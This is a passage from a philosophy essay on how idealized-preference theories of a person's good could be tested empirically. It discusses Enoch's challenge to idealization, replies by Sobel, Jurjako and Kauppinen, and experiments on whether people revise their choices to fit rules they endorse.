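| 4 | 12% | 22% |
| 8 | 6% | 25% |
| 16 | 3% | 23% |

In the middle column, the changes halve each time. If that continues, all later changes together will come to no more than 3% (1.5% + 0.75% + ...), and the 16-hour verdict is a good stand-in for the verdict after any longer period. Nothing in the last column suggests that the verdicts will ever settle. No finite record could refute the claim that they will settle eventually, so to keep the test meaningful, a defender of the theory has to say in advance roughly how soon verdicts should settle.

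The middle column could also be misleading, as the two impurities were. People like to appear consistent, so they may repeat their earlier answers even after privately changing their minds. The tester can check this by asking some randomly chosen participants for a verdict only after all 16 hours. If they accept the job at a very different rate from the participants who answered at every stage, the repeated questions probably affected the answers.

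Not all instability counts against a theory. Chochinov and colleagues found that the will to live of some palliative care patients changed greatly overnight, but the patients were not always calm, so this does not show that calm verdicts are unstable. The 35 people whose answer was different after a year abroad are a problem for a theory that treats experience as a further source of relevant information, because their briefed verdict had not settled, but not for a theory that asks only for calm, briefed verdicts. Williams, who asks which actions a person could reach by deliberating, can accept that different orders of deliberation lead to different conclusions.

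### Tests that cannot fail

A tester can remove the risk of failure by deciding whose answers count. If the tester excludes everyone who wavers, on the grounds that they can't have been calm, everyone left will have a stable verdict, whatever people are really like. Franklin describes an experiment at Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, that nearly had this fault. The original design recorded only events that produced a particle called a muon. Weak neutral currents, interactions that most particle physicists assumed did not exist, produce no muon, so the experiment could not have detected them. Discussions with theorists led the team to change the design before running the experiment, which became one of the first to find neutral currents.

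Deciding when to stop can have a similar effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) recounts how Einstein and Wander de Haas stopped looking for systematic errors in a measurement of the electron once their value agreed with their model. Other physicists repeated the measurement many times and settled on a value that disagreed with the model. A tester who keeps extending Ines's briefing until she gives the expected answer, and then declares her fully informed, makes the same mistake. Before the test, writing down the length of the briefing and the rules for excluding people would prevent this.

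A test can also be too easy even if it is possible to fail. Douven and Meijs measure how trivial a test is by how probable the hypothesis already is, given the other hypotheses that the test relies on. The closer that probability is to 1, the less the result can add. Swapping the last two items in a briefing of 50 would be a nearly trivial test of whether order matters, since almost everyone would expect the swap to make no difference.

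### Stability and authority

Suppose the theory passes properly designed versions of all these tests. People in its conditions reach a verdict, reach the same one regardless of the order in which they hear the facts, and stick to it. A sect could get the same results by isolating recruits for a month and repeating its teachings until they all gave the leader's answer to every question. But hardly anyone would accept those verdicts as what the recruits really want. Indoctrination may even produce stable verdicts more reliably than careful thought does, so stability alone is no reason to believe the authority claim, that verdicts under these conditions are the ones that count.

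Instability seems more informative, since it can leave a person with no single verdict to serve as an idealized preference. One could therefore reply to the critics that experiments can refute a theory's claim to authority by showing that its conditions yield unstable verdicts, even if experiments can't establish such a claim.

This reply is largely right, but it assumes that an idealized preference has to be a single, stable verdict, and no experiment establishes that. How much instability matters also depends on what verdicts are supposed to do. On the tracking view, there is already a fact about whether Oslo would be good for Ines. If she would accept after hearing the facts in one order and refuse after hearing them in the other, one of those verdicts is wrong. So if a share *f* of people would switch, the average error rate across the two orders is at least *f*/2. In the trial with 400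 people, *f* was at least about 14%, so the error rate was at least about 7%. Many useful instruments have higher error rates, and a defender could reasonably accept this one.

The same 14% are a bigger problem for the constituting view. Both verdicts come from the right conditions, and each would make its own answer true, so the job would be both worth taking and not worth taking for the same person. A defender could avoid this contradiction by saying that such people have no idealized preference about the job, and keeping the authority claim for the rest, at most 86%. That is consistent, but if Ines is among the 14%, an adviser who has to recommend something this week gets no help from the theory.

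The defender could instead add a condition, for example that people must hear the bad news first. Each person would then have a single verdict again. But a rule that people must hear the bad news last would also give each person a single verdict, and for some people it would be the opposite one. The defender needs a reason to prefer one order to the other, and the stability tests can't supply it, because verdicts could be equally stable under both.

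## Why idealize? Enoch's challenge and the replies to it

Someone who thinks Ines should hear the bad news first needs a reason for that order. In *Why idealize?* (2005), Enoch asks for such a reason for every condition an idealization theory imposes, even uncontroversial ones such as having the facts right. He is willing to grant that these theories give the right answers about what is good for people. But he asks why their defenders rely on idealized preferences instead of actual ones, and he concludes that most of them have no good reason to.

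### A watch and the time

It makes sense to check the time on a watch with a charged battery and a clean mechanism because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery could never mislead anyone. In Enoch's words, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". The owner might still replace the battery, but not to learn the time more reliably.

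Enoch says the natural answer to his question is that people improve the conditions of a judgment to make it a more reliable guide to something independent of it. On the tracking view, this is a good reason to let Ines sleep before she decides, since a tired person may misjudge whether Oslo would be good for her. On the constituting view, her rested verdict determines whether Oslo would be good for her, so there is no independent fact for her to misjudge when tired. A defender of that view who calls her rested verdict more accurate is treating it as a judgment about an independent fact, as the tracking view does.

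This creates a dilemma for subjectivists, who hold that something is good for a person because that person has the right kind of favorable attitude toward it. Basing a person's good on actual wants fits their view, but implies that it is good for a man to drink petrol he has mistaken for gin. Using idealized wants instead gives much better results, but Enoch argues that the only good reasons for idealizing come from the view that subjectivists reject.

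### Results and existing practice

Enoch argues that better results are not enough to justify idealizing, because many theories could give the same right answers. For example, someone could claim that whatever Ines wants today is good for her, and then list every exception. With a long enough list, this theory would never give a wrong answer, but it would explain nothing. Enoch suspects that subjectivists have done something similar, starting from actual wants, finding that these gave bad answers, and idealizing to fix them. He thinks none of them would have idealized if actual wants had given the right answers.

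Arthur Ripstein makes a related claim in his essay "Preference", which Sobel quotes. There are many possible idealizations, and Ripstein says that "there is no way to choose between them" without considering their results. But judging the results requires a standard of practical reason that does not come from the idealization.

The employer who sent 100 people abroad would run into this problem. For 65 of them, the verdict reached when calm and briefed matches the verdict reached after a year abroad. If she looks only at cases where the answer is obvious, and those are all among the 65, both sets of conditions do equally well. To learn which set does better for the other 35, she would need to know whether each of them should take the job.

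Lewis suggested that idealization comes from something people already do. When they are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust what they want afterwards more. Enoch accepts this description but thinks it supports the tracking view. In his opinion, people trust the fuller imagining because they believe, perhaps without realizing it, that it helps them detect values that were already there.

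Enoch illustrates the point with an invented theory of religious obligation, which Jurjako (2024) retells in *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*. Some philosophers who do not believe in God propose that an action is religiously required if and only if a prophet in ideal conditions would sense that it is. When asked why the conditions must be ideal, they reply that believers also trust prophets more in some conditions than in others. But believers do so because they think those conditions bring a prophet closer to the will of God. The philosophers think there is no such will, so they cannot use this explanation, and they have no other. Enoch thinks defenders of the constituting view are in the same position when they appeal to ordinary practice.

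Enoch makes one large concession to revisionary theories, which hold that ordinary thinking about value is confused and propose a replacement that keeps whatever is worth keeping. He accepts that such a theory can appeal to parts of existing practice without accepting the beliefs behind them. He therefore officially concludes only that non-revisionary idealizing theories probably cannot justify their idealizations. Sobel points out that Brandt, Lewis, Railton and Williams all offered their theories in a revisionary spirit, so the concession exempts several of Enoch's best-known targets.

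### The same dilemma for testers

Enoch did not discuss how to validate predictions, but one can apply his dilemma to a tester who has to choose conditions.

If the tracking view is right, the tester could in principle choose conditions the way a clockmaker chooses a mechanism, by seeing which produces the fewest errors. If the tester knew, for 200 people with job offers, whether each job really was worth taking, they could ask 100 of these people when rested and 100 when tired, and count the mistakes. If the rested group made 15 and the tired group 35, the tester would have an excellent reason to let Ines sleep. But while a clockmaker can get the correct time from another source, nobody has a list of the jobs that were really worth taking. The tester could instead check whether people were still in the job two years later, but people stay in bad jobs. Using how happy people said they were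 would assume a theory of what is good for them.

The tester could also calibrate the conditions indirectly, using tasks with known right answers, such as arithmetic and estimating probabilities. If tired people make more mistakes on these tasks, they probably also think less well about Oslo. This is a fair argument for requiring sleep, but it works less well for emotional conditions, because an anxious person might do worse than a calm one at arithmetic and still be better at noticing what a choice would make them lose.

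On the constituting view, the conditions can't be accurate or inaccurate, because there is no independent fact for them to track. The tester can still misread Ines's form, and the predictor can still get her answer wrong, but these are mistakes about what her verdict is. People who disagree about whether she should sleep first disagree about which conditions are right.

### Wanting the option as it really is

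Sobel argues that subjectivists can idealize without giving up their view, because better conditions can make a person more accurate about facts other than value. For Ines, these facts include the rent in Oslo and how a January afternoon there feels to someone like her. Better conditions help her see what each option would be like, and her attitude toward the options, once she sees them accurately, can still be what makes one of them good for her.

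Subjectivists need this accuracy because they already believe that getting something benefits Ines if she wants it, so her desire must be for that very thing. At the moment she is rejecting a job whose salary would barely cover her rent, which is not the job the hospital has offered her. Sobel allows that it makes sense to say people want things they are misinformed about. But he thinks that such a desire is, in a sense, for the option as they falsely imagine it, and that this is what people mean when they say they didn't "really" want something. Informed desires belong together because they respond to what their objects are actually like, whether or not they match anyone's intuitions about what is good for the person.

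To show that someone can choose conditions for this reason alone, Sobel describes a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The taster cleanses their palate between flavors and is about equally hungry for each. The experimenter varies the order so that the taste of toothpaste does not always spoil the same flavor. The people involved, including the designer, need not know which flavor is winning, and they can see why toothpaste is a problem without having an opinion about which flavor ought to win.

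This is a good answer to Ripstein's claim that idealizations can only be compared by their results. Sobel also denies that considering results always requires an independent standard, but he does not argue for this or rely on it. He adds that philosophers who wanted to rig a theory would hardly have chosen full information, since critics often complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want.

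Testers have more opportunity to rig their conditions, because they can see the answers a real briefing produces. In the earlier example, a fuller briefing changed 12 answers and made predictor B the winner instead of A. A tester who had tried both briefings could choose the one that favored their own model. To prevent this, someone who has not seen the predictions could write the briefing before anyone gives a verdict. That would make the test blind in Sobel's sense, although the writer would still need a good reason for what the briefing includes.

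Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, distinguishes substantive idealizations, which require people to want what is worth wanting, from procedural ones, which don't rule out any object in advance. He notes that a theory could privilege what people want on Tuesdays, while wearing a hat, or on heroin, and still seem procedural. Being procedural is therefore not enough to justify an idealization. Sobel rejects these conditions because they don't help reveal what the person really cares about. Having an accurate picture of the options plausibly does help reveal this.

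Sobel's reason for idealizing also helps us decide which facts to tell Ines, a question that Brandt's definition of relevant information answered badly. A fact belongs in the briefing if it helps her picture what the options would be like for her. The survey of 500 foreign workers therefore belongs there even if it leaves her unmoved, and the tester should present the lonely nurse's story as one case among many.

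Sobel mentions another possible reason for idealizing, which is that a better-informed person is more rational. He sets it aside because it does not fit what Williams and Lewis proposed. Williams asked only that people avoid false beliefs, and Lewis only that they imagine the option accurately. If the aim were to make people more rational, every additional truth would help, including the number of bolts in the hospital roof.

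### How far accuracy reaches

This reasoning supports correcting Ines's beliefs about rent and giving her some experience of a Norwegian winter. It also supports letting her sleep first if tiredness makes Oslo look gloomier than it is. But if she is tired and still pictures Oslo accurately, she already wants to refuse the option as it really is, so Sobel's reason for idealizing gives the tester no grounds for waiting until she has slept.

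The ice-cream test has the same gap. It requires tasters to be equally hungry for each flavor, but it does not say how hungry. Suppose someone rates two flavors out of 10 in two sessions:

| | Before lunch | After lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 9 | 4 |
| Lemon | 7 | 6 |

Each session treats the flavors equally and accurately shows what eating them is like in that state. The person prefers chocolate in the session before lunch and lemon in the one after it. The obvious solution is to describe the options more precisely. If the person is choosing a dessert to follow a large meal, the session after lunch is the right one to use.

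That works when the person's state is part of the option. For example, a patient deciding about treatment may face many breathless nights, so an accurate picture has to include them. But the patient could be breathing easily or gasping while considering that picture, and might decide differently even if the picture were equally accurate both times. Someone who thinks only the calm decision counts needs a further argument.

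The person judging may also be in a different mood from the person acting. In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2026), Jurjako retells Michael Smith's example of a squash player who has lost so badly that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A calm version of the player would walk over and shake hands. But if the furious player tried that, he might hit the opponent after all, so his calm self would advise him to leave the court politely. Jurjako, like Smith, thinks this advice is a better guide to what someone has reason to do than what their calm self would do. A tester who asks calm people what they would do could therefore be using the wrong proxy. It would be better to ask what they would advise themselves to do in the state they are actually in when they act.

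Sobel's argument is even less help in deciding how long people should reflect. Longer reflection is useful while Ines is still learning what the options involve. But if she then changes her mind on the fourth day without learning or forgetting anything, her desires on the third and fourth days are both for the options as they are. She may have weighed her career against her family more carefully, which might be a good reason to prefer the later verdict, but her picture of the options is no more accurate than it was the day before.

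### Too many lives for one person

Even within its scope, accuracy may require something impossible. To compare all the lives open to her, Ines would have to know what each would be like from the inside. David Velleman in 1988, Sobel himself in 1994, and Connie Rosati and Don Loeb in 1995 all doubted that anyone could know this. Sobel's example was a first kiss. People have many possible first kisses, but after experiencing a few of them, they can no longer find out what the next would be like for someone who had never kissed anyone.

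The same thing happens on a larger scale with Oslo and Lisbon. If Ines lived 20 years in Oslo and then 20 in Lisbon, she might miss her Norwegian friends or be relieved to be rid of the snow, so she would not experience Lisbon as she would have if she had never left. If she forgot Oslo first, she would experience Lisbon properly but could no longer compare the two. If she recovered both sets of memories at the end, she would be comparing the two lives as someone unlike either of the people who had lived them.

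This also affects the employer's trial year. By the end, people know far more about working abroad than any briefing could have taught them. But they have also made friends there and lost touch with people at home, and they have only an old or imagined picture of the year they would have had at home. Their verdicts are better informed about working abroad but in some ways worse informed about staying home, so accuracy favors the experienced verdict less clearly than it first seems to.

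One response is to avoid the comparison. According to Sobel, some subjectivists, including Chris Heathwood, think it is enough to know which desires a person satisfies in each life and how strong they are. Suppose that in Oslo Ines would satisfy desires with a total strength of 40 and leave desires with a total strength of 15 unsatisfied. In Lisbon the figures would be 35 and 5. On a simple version of the view, Lisbon is better by 30 to 25, and Ines never has to picture both lives at once. But a tester would need to measure the strength of her desires on the same scale in both lives, and she can live only one of them.

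The objection is serious for theories on which a single fully informed verdict settles what is good for someone, and Sobel accepts that full-information theories would be weaker if nobody could make sense of the perfect forecast. It is less serious for correcting particular mistakes. Ines can learn the real rent without living 40 years twice, and learning it does not make her picture of Lisbon worse. The problem arises with conditions that change the person, as long experience does, because adding more of them does not always bring her closer to the ideal.

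### Whether actual wants are the starting point

Enoch's case depends on the claim that subjectivists should start from actual wants and need a special reason to depart from them. He admits that if their motives were neutral between actual and idealized wants, the better results of idealizing would be reason enough to do it, but he argues that their motives are not neutral. Railton wants a person's good to suit that person, and Williams wants reasons to be able to explain what people do. Enoch thinks both concerns are about actual people, since nobody meets their idealized versions.

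Sobel thinks this misreads Railton and Williams. Railton feared a conception of a person's good that would leave that person unmoved, but people are not usually alienated from what they would want if they knew more. If someone would love butter pecan ice cream on trying it, it already suits them. Visitors to a town ask locals where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse the advice because the resulting desire might feel foreign. Williams wanted reasons to be capable of motivating someone who deliberates well. He also wanted to allow that people can fail to be moved by reasons they have, which would be impossible if a reason had to motivate them as they are.

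Donald Hubin offers subjectivists a way to rely on actual desires without counting all of them. He counts only intrinsic desires (desires for things for their own sake) and whatever would in fact satisfy them. The man with the glass of petrol wants a gin and tonic, and petrol would not satisfy that desire, so Hubin doesn't need to appeal to an idealized version of him. Enoch asks Hubin, too, to justify counting some desires and not others.

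Sobel thinks this reply undermines Enoch's starting point. If every restriction needs a special reason, the default must be to count every desire a person has, including ones they would like to be rid of. But the default was attractive only because it kept people's good from being alien to them, and a smoker who hates wanting cigarettes is alienated from that desire. Rosati's alternative, which also gives authority to the standards people actually accept, at least avoids that result.

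Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He again begins by observing that philosophers who tie value to people's responses rarely count all actual responses. His question to Hubin about why only some desires matter applies to Sobel too. A desire may be more genuinely for its object when it is accurate, but that alone does not show that accurate desires are what make things good.

Sobel still seems to have the better argument about information. If Ines accepts, she will get the actual job, with its actual salary, and it would be odd for a subjectivist to let her attitude toward some other job decide whether this one is good for her. The demand for a reason to idealize has more force when her picture of the job is already accurate and someone still wants to discount her verdict.

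### Mistakes without independent facts

Jurjako offers a more general reason for idealizing, which is that people can be wrong about their reasons. On his account, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if they would be disposed, when rational, to do it on the basis of that fact. Being rational mostly means picking up information reliably and avoiding thoughts and actions that defeat one's own concerns. This condition explains how the man holding the petrol can be mistaken in thinking he has a reason to drink it, even though his reasons depend on his responses.

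Jurjako compares reasons with colors. Different mixtures of wavelengths can look exactly the same, and hues form a circle, running from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, while wavelengths lie on a line. Some philosophers and scientists therefore reject the common view that color is a property objects have by themselves. They conclude that an object is red because it tends to look red to normal observers under normal conditions. On this view, looking red still differs from being red. A red car in a parking lot with orange lamps may not look red, so even if color depends on observers' responses, someone who wants to know the car's color has good reason to look again in daylight.

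Jokes are a similar case. Few people think a joke could be funny if nobody would ever find it funny. But someone who laughs at a politician's quip may learn that they misheard the question it answered, and decide it wasn't funny after all. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that people improve the conditions under which they judge only because they believe in facts that don't depend on anyone's responses.

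Jurjako also questions whether ordinary people believe in such facts about right and wrong. In a 2013 study by Jennifer Wright, Piper Grandjean and Cullen McWhite, about 60% of participants classed stem cell research, assisted suicide and early abortion as moral issues, but most of these people treated disagreement about them as a matter of personal opinion. Enoch anticipated such evidence. He thinks the commitments built into a practice matter more than what participants say about it, much as people can follow grammatical rules they describe wrongly. In *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?* (2026), Sun challenges Jurjako's account more generally, and Jurjako says that Sun reads the surveys as neutral on whether morality is objective. Jurjako replies that neutrality is enough for his purpose, because Enoch needs ordinary practice to presuppose independent facts.

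Some critics doubt that the comparison with color helps if ordinary people do believe in values that are independent of people's responses. Attila Tanyi notes that little important changes when people revise their theory of color, whereas reasons might lose their authority if they turned out to depend on people's responses. Jurjako expects moral practice to survive such a discovery, because people would still need to live together, but he calls this a hunch.

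Another critic, Voin Milevski, makes a charge of circularity similar to the one against testers. If a correct judgment about reasons is simply one that a rational person would endorse in ideal conditions, there may be no independent way to tell correct judgments from incorrect ones. Jurjako answers that a theory of what reasons are is different from a method of finding them. By analogy, the science of vision supports a theory of what green is, and we can then check whether an object is green by looking at it under normal light. The argument for the theory is not circular because it did not rely on those checks.

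This is a good defense of the constituting view in general, but a tester needs to know which conditions are normal. For color, the answer is plausibly daylight. Jurjako suggests that color vision evolved to help animals recognize things such as food and mates, which it does most reliably in daylight. We have no equally good reason to say that a person judges a job under normal conditions when calm and briefed, or after a year abroad. Either choice would allow people to be mistaken, but so would a rule that counted only verdicts reached on Tuesdays. The possibility of error therefore explains why a subjectivist needs some conditions, but not which ones.

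### Trouble by one's own lights

Kauppinen's *Fittingness and Idealization* starts from the trouble people get into when they act on whatever they happen to feel. They quarrel with their neighbors, lose interest in what they buy, damage their health and end up with garish wallpaper. They themselves dislike these outcomes, so they have a practical reason to correct their first reactions. Kauppinen thinks a point of view is ideal when adopting it most reliably avoids the problems that uncorrected attitudes cause. People can care about avoiding these problems without believing in values independent of all responses.

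He also uses this to explain the practice that Enoch took as evidence that people believe in independent values. He suggests that people trust desires based on good acquaintance with an option because choices based on poor acquaintance do not satisfy them for long. This explanation is simpler than Enoch's and applies equally well to preferences about ice cream.

Kauppinen thinks that Sobel's reply covers at most one part of what is good for a person and does not address moral or aesthetic value. His own account sets different idealizing conditions for each kind of value, because each deals with a different problem. To avoid conflict with others, people take the view of an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator. To get more pleasure from art, they rely on experienced and unprejudiced critics. To serve their own long-term interests, they gather information, consider what they will want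 later, and try to make their desires coherent. So if Ines's father is seriously ill, an impartial spectator might want her to stay in Lisbon, while an adviser concerned only with her own interests might want her to go. A company that claims to predict her idealized preference would have to say which of these it means.

Unlike Sobel's argument, this one can justify conditions on mood and time for reflection, and it gives testers something to measure. Suppose 400 people have to decide whether to take a job abroad. Half, chosen at random, answer at once, and the other half sleep on it. A year later, 60 in the first group and 40 in the second wish they had chosen differently. That difference would be a good reason to let Ines sleep before she answers, and the tester would not need to know which jobs were worth taking.

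But a wish to have chosen differently is itself a verdict, and people might give different verdicts in February and June, so the tester has to decide when to ask. Conditions can also reduce regret in the wrong way. If a talk about the dangers of ambition persuaded people to expect little from life, they might be content with either choice, and the talk would pass the test. Kauppinen could reply that most people would now object to becoming content that way, so it counts as trouble by their own standards. This is plausible, but it judges what people want after the talk by what they want before it, which gives some authority to verdicts that nobody has idealized yet. He acknowledges that people will disagree about what the problems are and how best to solve them.

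Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, thinks that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles can be in a subjectivist theory. He agrees that subjectivists have to idealize people's attitudes, and says that this follows from the core of their view, but not in the way most of them suppose. Ines's case shows why it helps to distinguish these roles. Telling her the real rent corrects her picture of Oslo. Waiting until her brother has stopped pressing her is meant to reveal which of her wishes are her own, even if he has told her nothing false. Sobel's argument is a good reason to tell her the rent, but a tester needs a different reason to wait for her brother to stop.

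## Letting the person's own standards set the conditions

Ines could supply that reason herself. If she says that she doesn't trust decisions she makes while her brother is pressing her, the tester can wait for him to stop without first settling whether family pressure distorts people's judgment in general. The tester could choose every other condition in the same way:

1. Before briefing Ines, ask her under which conditions she would trust her own decision about the job.
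2. Write down her answer and stick to it.
3. Have the predictor predict her verdict under those conditions.
4. Bring the conditions about, ask her for a verdict, and compare it with the prediction.

Ines might ask for the real figures, two good nights' sleep, and a week without calls from her brother. Another applicant might want his brother's advice and not care about sleep. The tester would score each prediction against the verdict that person gives under their own conditions.

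Suppose the employer who sent 100 people abroad had asked them beforehand which verdict they would trust more, the calm, briefed one or the one after a year abroad. The answer doesn't matter for the 65 people whose two verdicts agree. Of the other 35, say 20 trust the calm, briefed verdict more and 15 trust the one after a year abroad.

| | Correct on the 65 undisputed people | Matches the calm verdict of the 20 who trust it | Matches the experienced verdict of the 15 who trust it | Total |
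|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 56 | 17 | 2 | 75 |
| Predictor B | 56 | 4 | 12 | 72 |

A wins by 3, and the employer did not have to decide how much weight calm or experience deserves. But B would have won by 74 to 73 if just two of the 20 people for whom A predicted the calm verdict and B the experienced one had said they trusted experience more.

People state their conditions before anyone sees a verdict, so the tester can't pick conditions that favor a particular predictor. The procedure still relies on an idealization theory, because it assumes that the verdicts that count are those people give under conditions they trust. Brandt would reject that assumption for someone who trusted only decisions made without thinking vividly about the facts. But the theory is modest, and it doesn't require choosing between calm and experience.

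Connie Rosati defended a philosophical version of the idea in 1996. Internalists about a person's good hold that something can be good for someone only if that person could care about it. Rosati's two-tier internalism holds that something can be good for Ines only if she would care about it for her actual self under some conditions C, and only if she would care, under ordinary optimal conditions, about what she would want in C. Ordinary optimal conditions are the everyday ones in which people think well about such questions, when they are awake, calm, not drugged or hypnotized, and not overlooking readily available information.

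AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky included a similar idea in a 2004 proposal about which goals to give a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if, among other improvements, they knew more and thought faster, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". People's own wishes would therefore determine how the AI idealizes their preferences. The phrase doesn't specify whether these are people's current wishes or the wishes they would have after some idealization, and the two readings face different problems.

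### Whether rules or choices give way

Asking people for their standards is useful only if they still accept those standards when they face particular decisions. Two experiments have examined whether they do, but the standards were rules for choosing between lotteries, not conditions such as sleep, so the results are only indirect evidence about the procedure.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, six rules that decision theorists often treat as requirements of rational choice. For each rule, participants could have a choice made for them according to the rule or make it themselves, and their decision could affect their pay. About 85% adopted a typical rule. The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule to identify people who would agree to anything, and only about 10% adopted a typical opposite.

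Participants then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to produce violations. People who had adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not adopted it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their own choices, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

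| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an option you did not pick should not change your pick | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Make the same choice every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Pick the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
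| Mixing both lotteries with the same third one should not change your pick | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Replacing that third lottery with another should not change your pick | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The six opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Overall, people changed their choices to fit the rule more than three times as often as they dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. This result is encouraging for the procedure because it suggests that many people see their general standards as a reason to correct a particular verdict.

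But in more than a third of the conflicts, people kept both the rule and the choices that broke it. Some were probably tired, since people left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, although that difference too could be chance. Others may not have understood the conflict, or may have thought that a good rule can have exceptions.

People also changed 20% of their conflicting choices to fit the opposite rules, which hardly anyone would defend, so some of the revisions probably reflect a general willingness to follow a rule shown on the screen. This problem was worse in an online follow-up with 500 people, which tested only the rule about mixing in a third lottery. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in the same share. Those who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were about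 twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average changed their choices about as often as they dropped the rule (27% and 30%).

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the original experiment so that people with many violations did not count for more than others. They found that people were clearly more willing to change their choices to fit a rule than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules, the first two in the table. For the rule about making the same choice every time, only 5% of participants had adopted the opposite, so there was little to compare it with. The other three rules involve combining probabilities, and Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognize a violation of such a rule even when someone points it out.

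They also ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, using the rule about removing an option. Participants who had broken a rule they had adopted changed an average of 21% of the conflicting choices to fit it, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This supports the original finding, though the effect is much smaller. But 78% adopted the rule and 51% adopted its opposite, so at least 29% adopted two contradictory standards, which is more worrying for the procedure.

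### Savage's axiom

The second experiment concerns a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage made famous. The economist Maurice Allais devised an example in which someone draws one of 100 tickets and chooses first between A and B, then between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
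| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A and D. According to Savage's axiom, often called the sure-thing principle, they should ignore tickets 12–100, because those tickets pay the same whichever option they choose within a pair. Without those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D, so anyone who prefers A should also prefer C. Allais thought that choosing A and D was reasonable, since A is certain to make the person rich, while C and D both offer a small chance of it. Savage broke the axiom when Allais put such choices to him in 1952. He later reversed one of his preferences and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

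In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people hypothetical choices of this kind. Those who had broken the axiom read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read an argument for Allais's position. Everyone then chose again. Few people changed their minds, and breaking the axiom remained the most common pattern.

The sample was small and no money was at stake, but Humphrey and Kruse have since repeated the experiment with 147 people and real payments. Sixty people broke the axiom before reading an argument and 61 did afterwards, but many people had switched. The 60 who broke it at first read Savage's argument, and 32 of them switched to obeying it. The other 87 read the argument for Allais's position, and 33 of them switched to breaking it. If the experimenters had used only Savage's argument, and the other 87 had kept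 obeying the axiom, the number of violations would have fallen from 60 to 28, and the axiom would have looked like a standard that most people accept on reflection.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people to endorse abstract rules before making any choices, whereas Humphrey and Kruse confronted people directly with arguments. An abstract rule can seem obvious until someone sees what it requires. The findings also conflict less than they appear to, because Savage's axiom is closely related to the rule about mixing in a third lottery, for which Nielsen and Rehbeck's own evidence is weak.

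Together, the experiments suggest that people often revise particular choices to fit simple rules they understand, but don't reliably do so when the rules are complicated. A tester who asks Ines which conditions she trusts should therefore also tell her what they involve. She might agree to "full information" but feel differently once she learns that it includes her parents' private opinions of her.

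### Problems with using actual standards

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described the constituting view as something like his best guess about what makes things valuable. But he doubts that people's actual standards can pick out the right idealization, partly because people are torn about procedures as well as about what to want. Ines may think on Monday that a decision like this is hers to make alone, and on Sunday, after lunch with her parents, that nobody should move abroad without hearing their family out. The tester could ask her to decide which standard she really accepts, but her answer might also depend on the day she is asked. Carlsmith compares such a request to telling a group that disagrees about voting procedures to vote on the matter using the best procedure.

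A defender might reply that Ines has a settled way of working out what she values, even if she can't describe it, and that the tester only needs to let it run. Carlsmith doubts this, because how a person reflects may depend on the weather, what they had for breakfast, or which books they read first. If so, a tester who treats one course of reflection as the person's plan and the others as noise is making a substantial interpretation. A tester can find out how common the problem is by asking people for their conditions twice, a few weeks apart. The objection is much weaker for people who give the same answer both times.

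Even a settled standard may not deserve the authority that the procedure gives it. Carlsmith imagines a woman called Harriet who has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail, and who wishes she didn't. Both the desire and the wish are just attitudes of Harriet's, and Carlsmith asks why the idealized Harriet should keep the wish and lose the desire because the wish is about another attitude.

Harriet is an easy case because her desire is cruel. Suppose instead that a man longs to paint, but his parents taught him that painting is for idlers, and he wishes the longing would go away. Most people would probably favor his longing over his wish. That suggests they favored Harriet's wish because of what she wished for, not because wishes about desires always deserve priority.

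The same question arises if Ines says she distrusts decisions she makes when homesick. The procedure would then set aside her homesick verdicts because of her opinion about homesickness, even though they might be a better guide to how she would feel in Oslo. A defender could say that somebody has to choose the conditions, and that Ines has a better claim to do so than the tester. This is a good reason to prefer her standards to the tester's, but it doesn't show that they should override her own verdicts.

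Experimenters can avoid giving either kind of attitude priority. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people drop a rule as easily as change a choice. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked people hypothetical questions about risk, showed them which of their answers were inconsistent with one another, and let them reconsider. According to Nielsen and Rehbeck, participants in that study never saw the underlying axiom, so no explicit rule was given priority. But neither design fits well with fixing the conditions in advance. If Ines can revise her conditions after seeing what they lead her to conclude, she can keep revising them until she gets the answer she hoped for. People also need some way to weigh standards and verdicts against each other, as Carlsmith notes.

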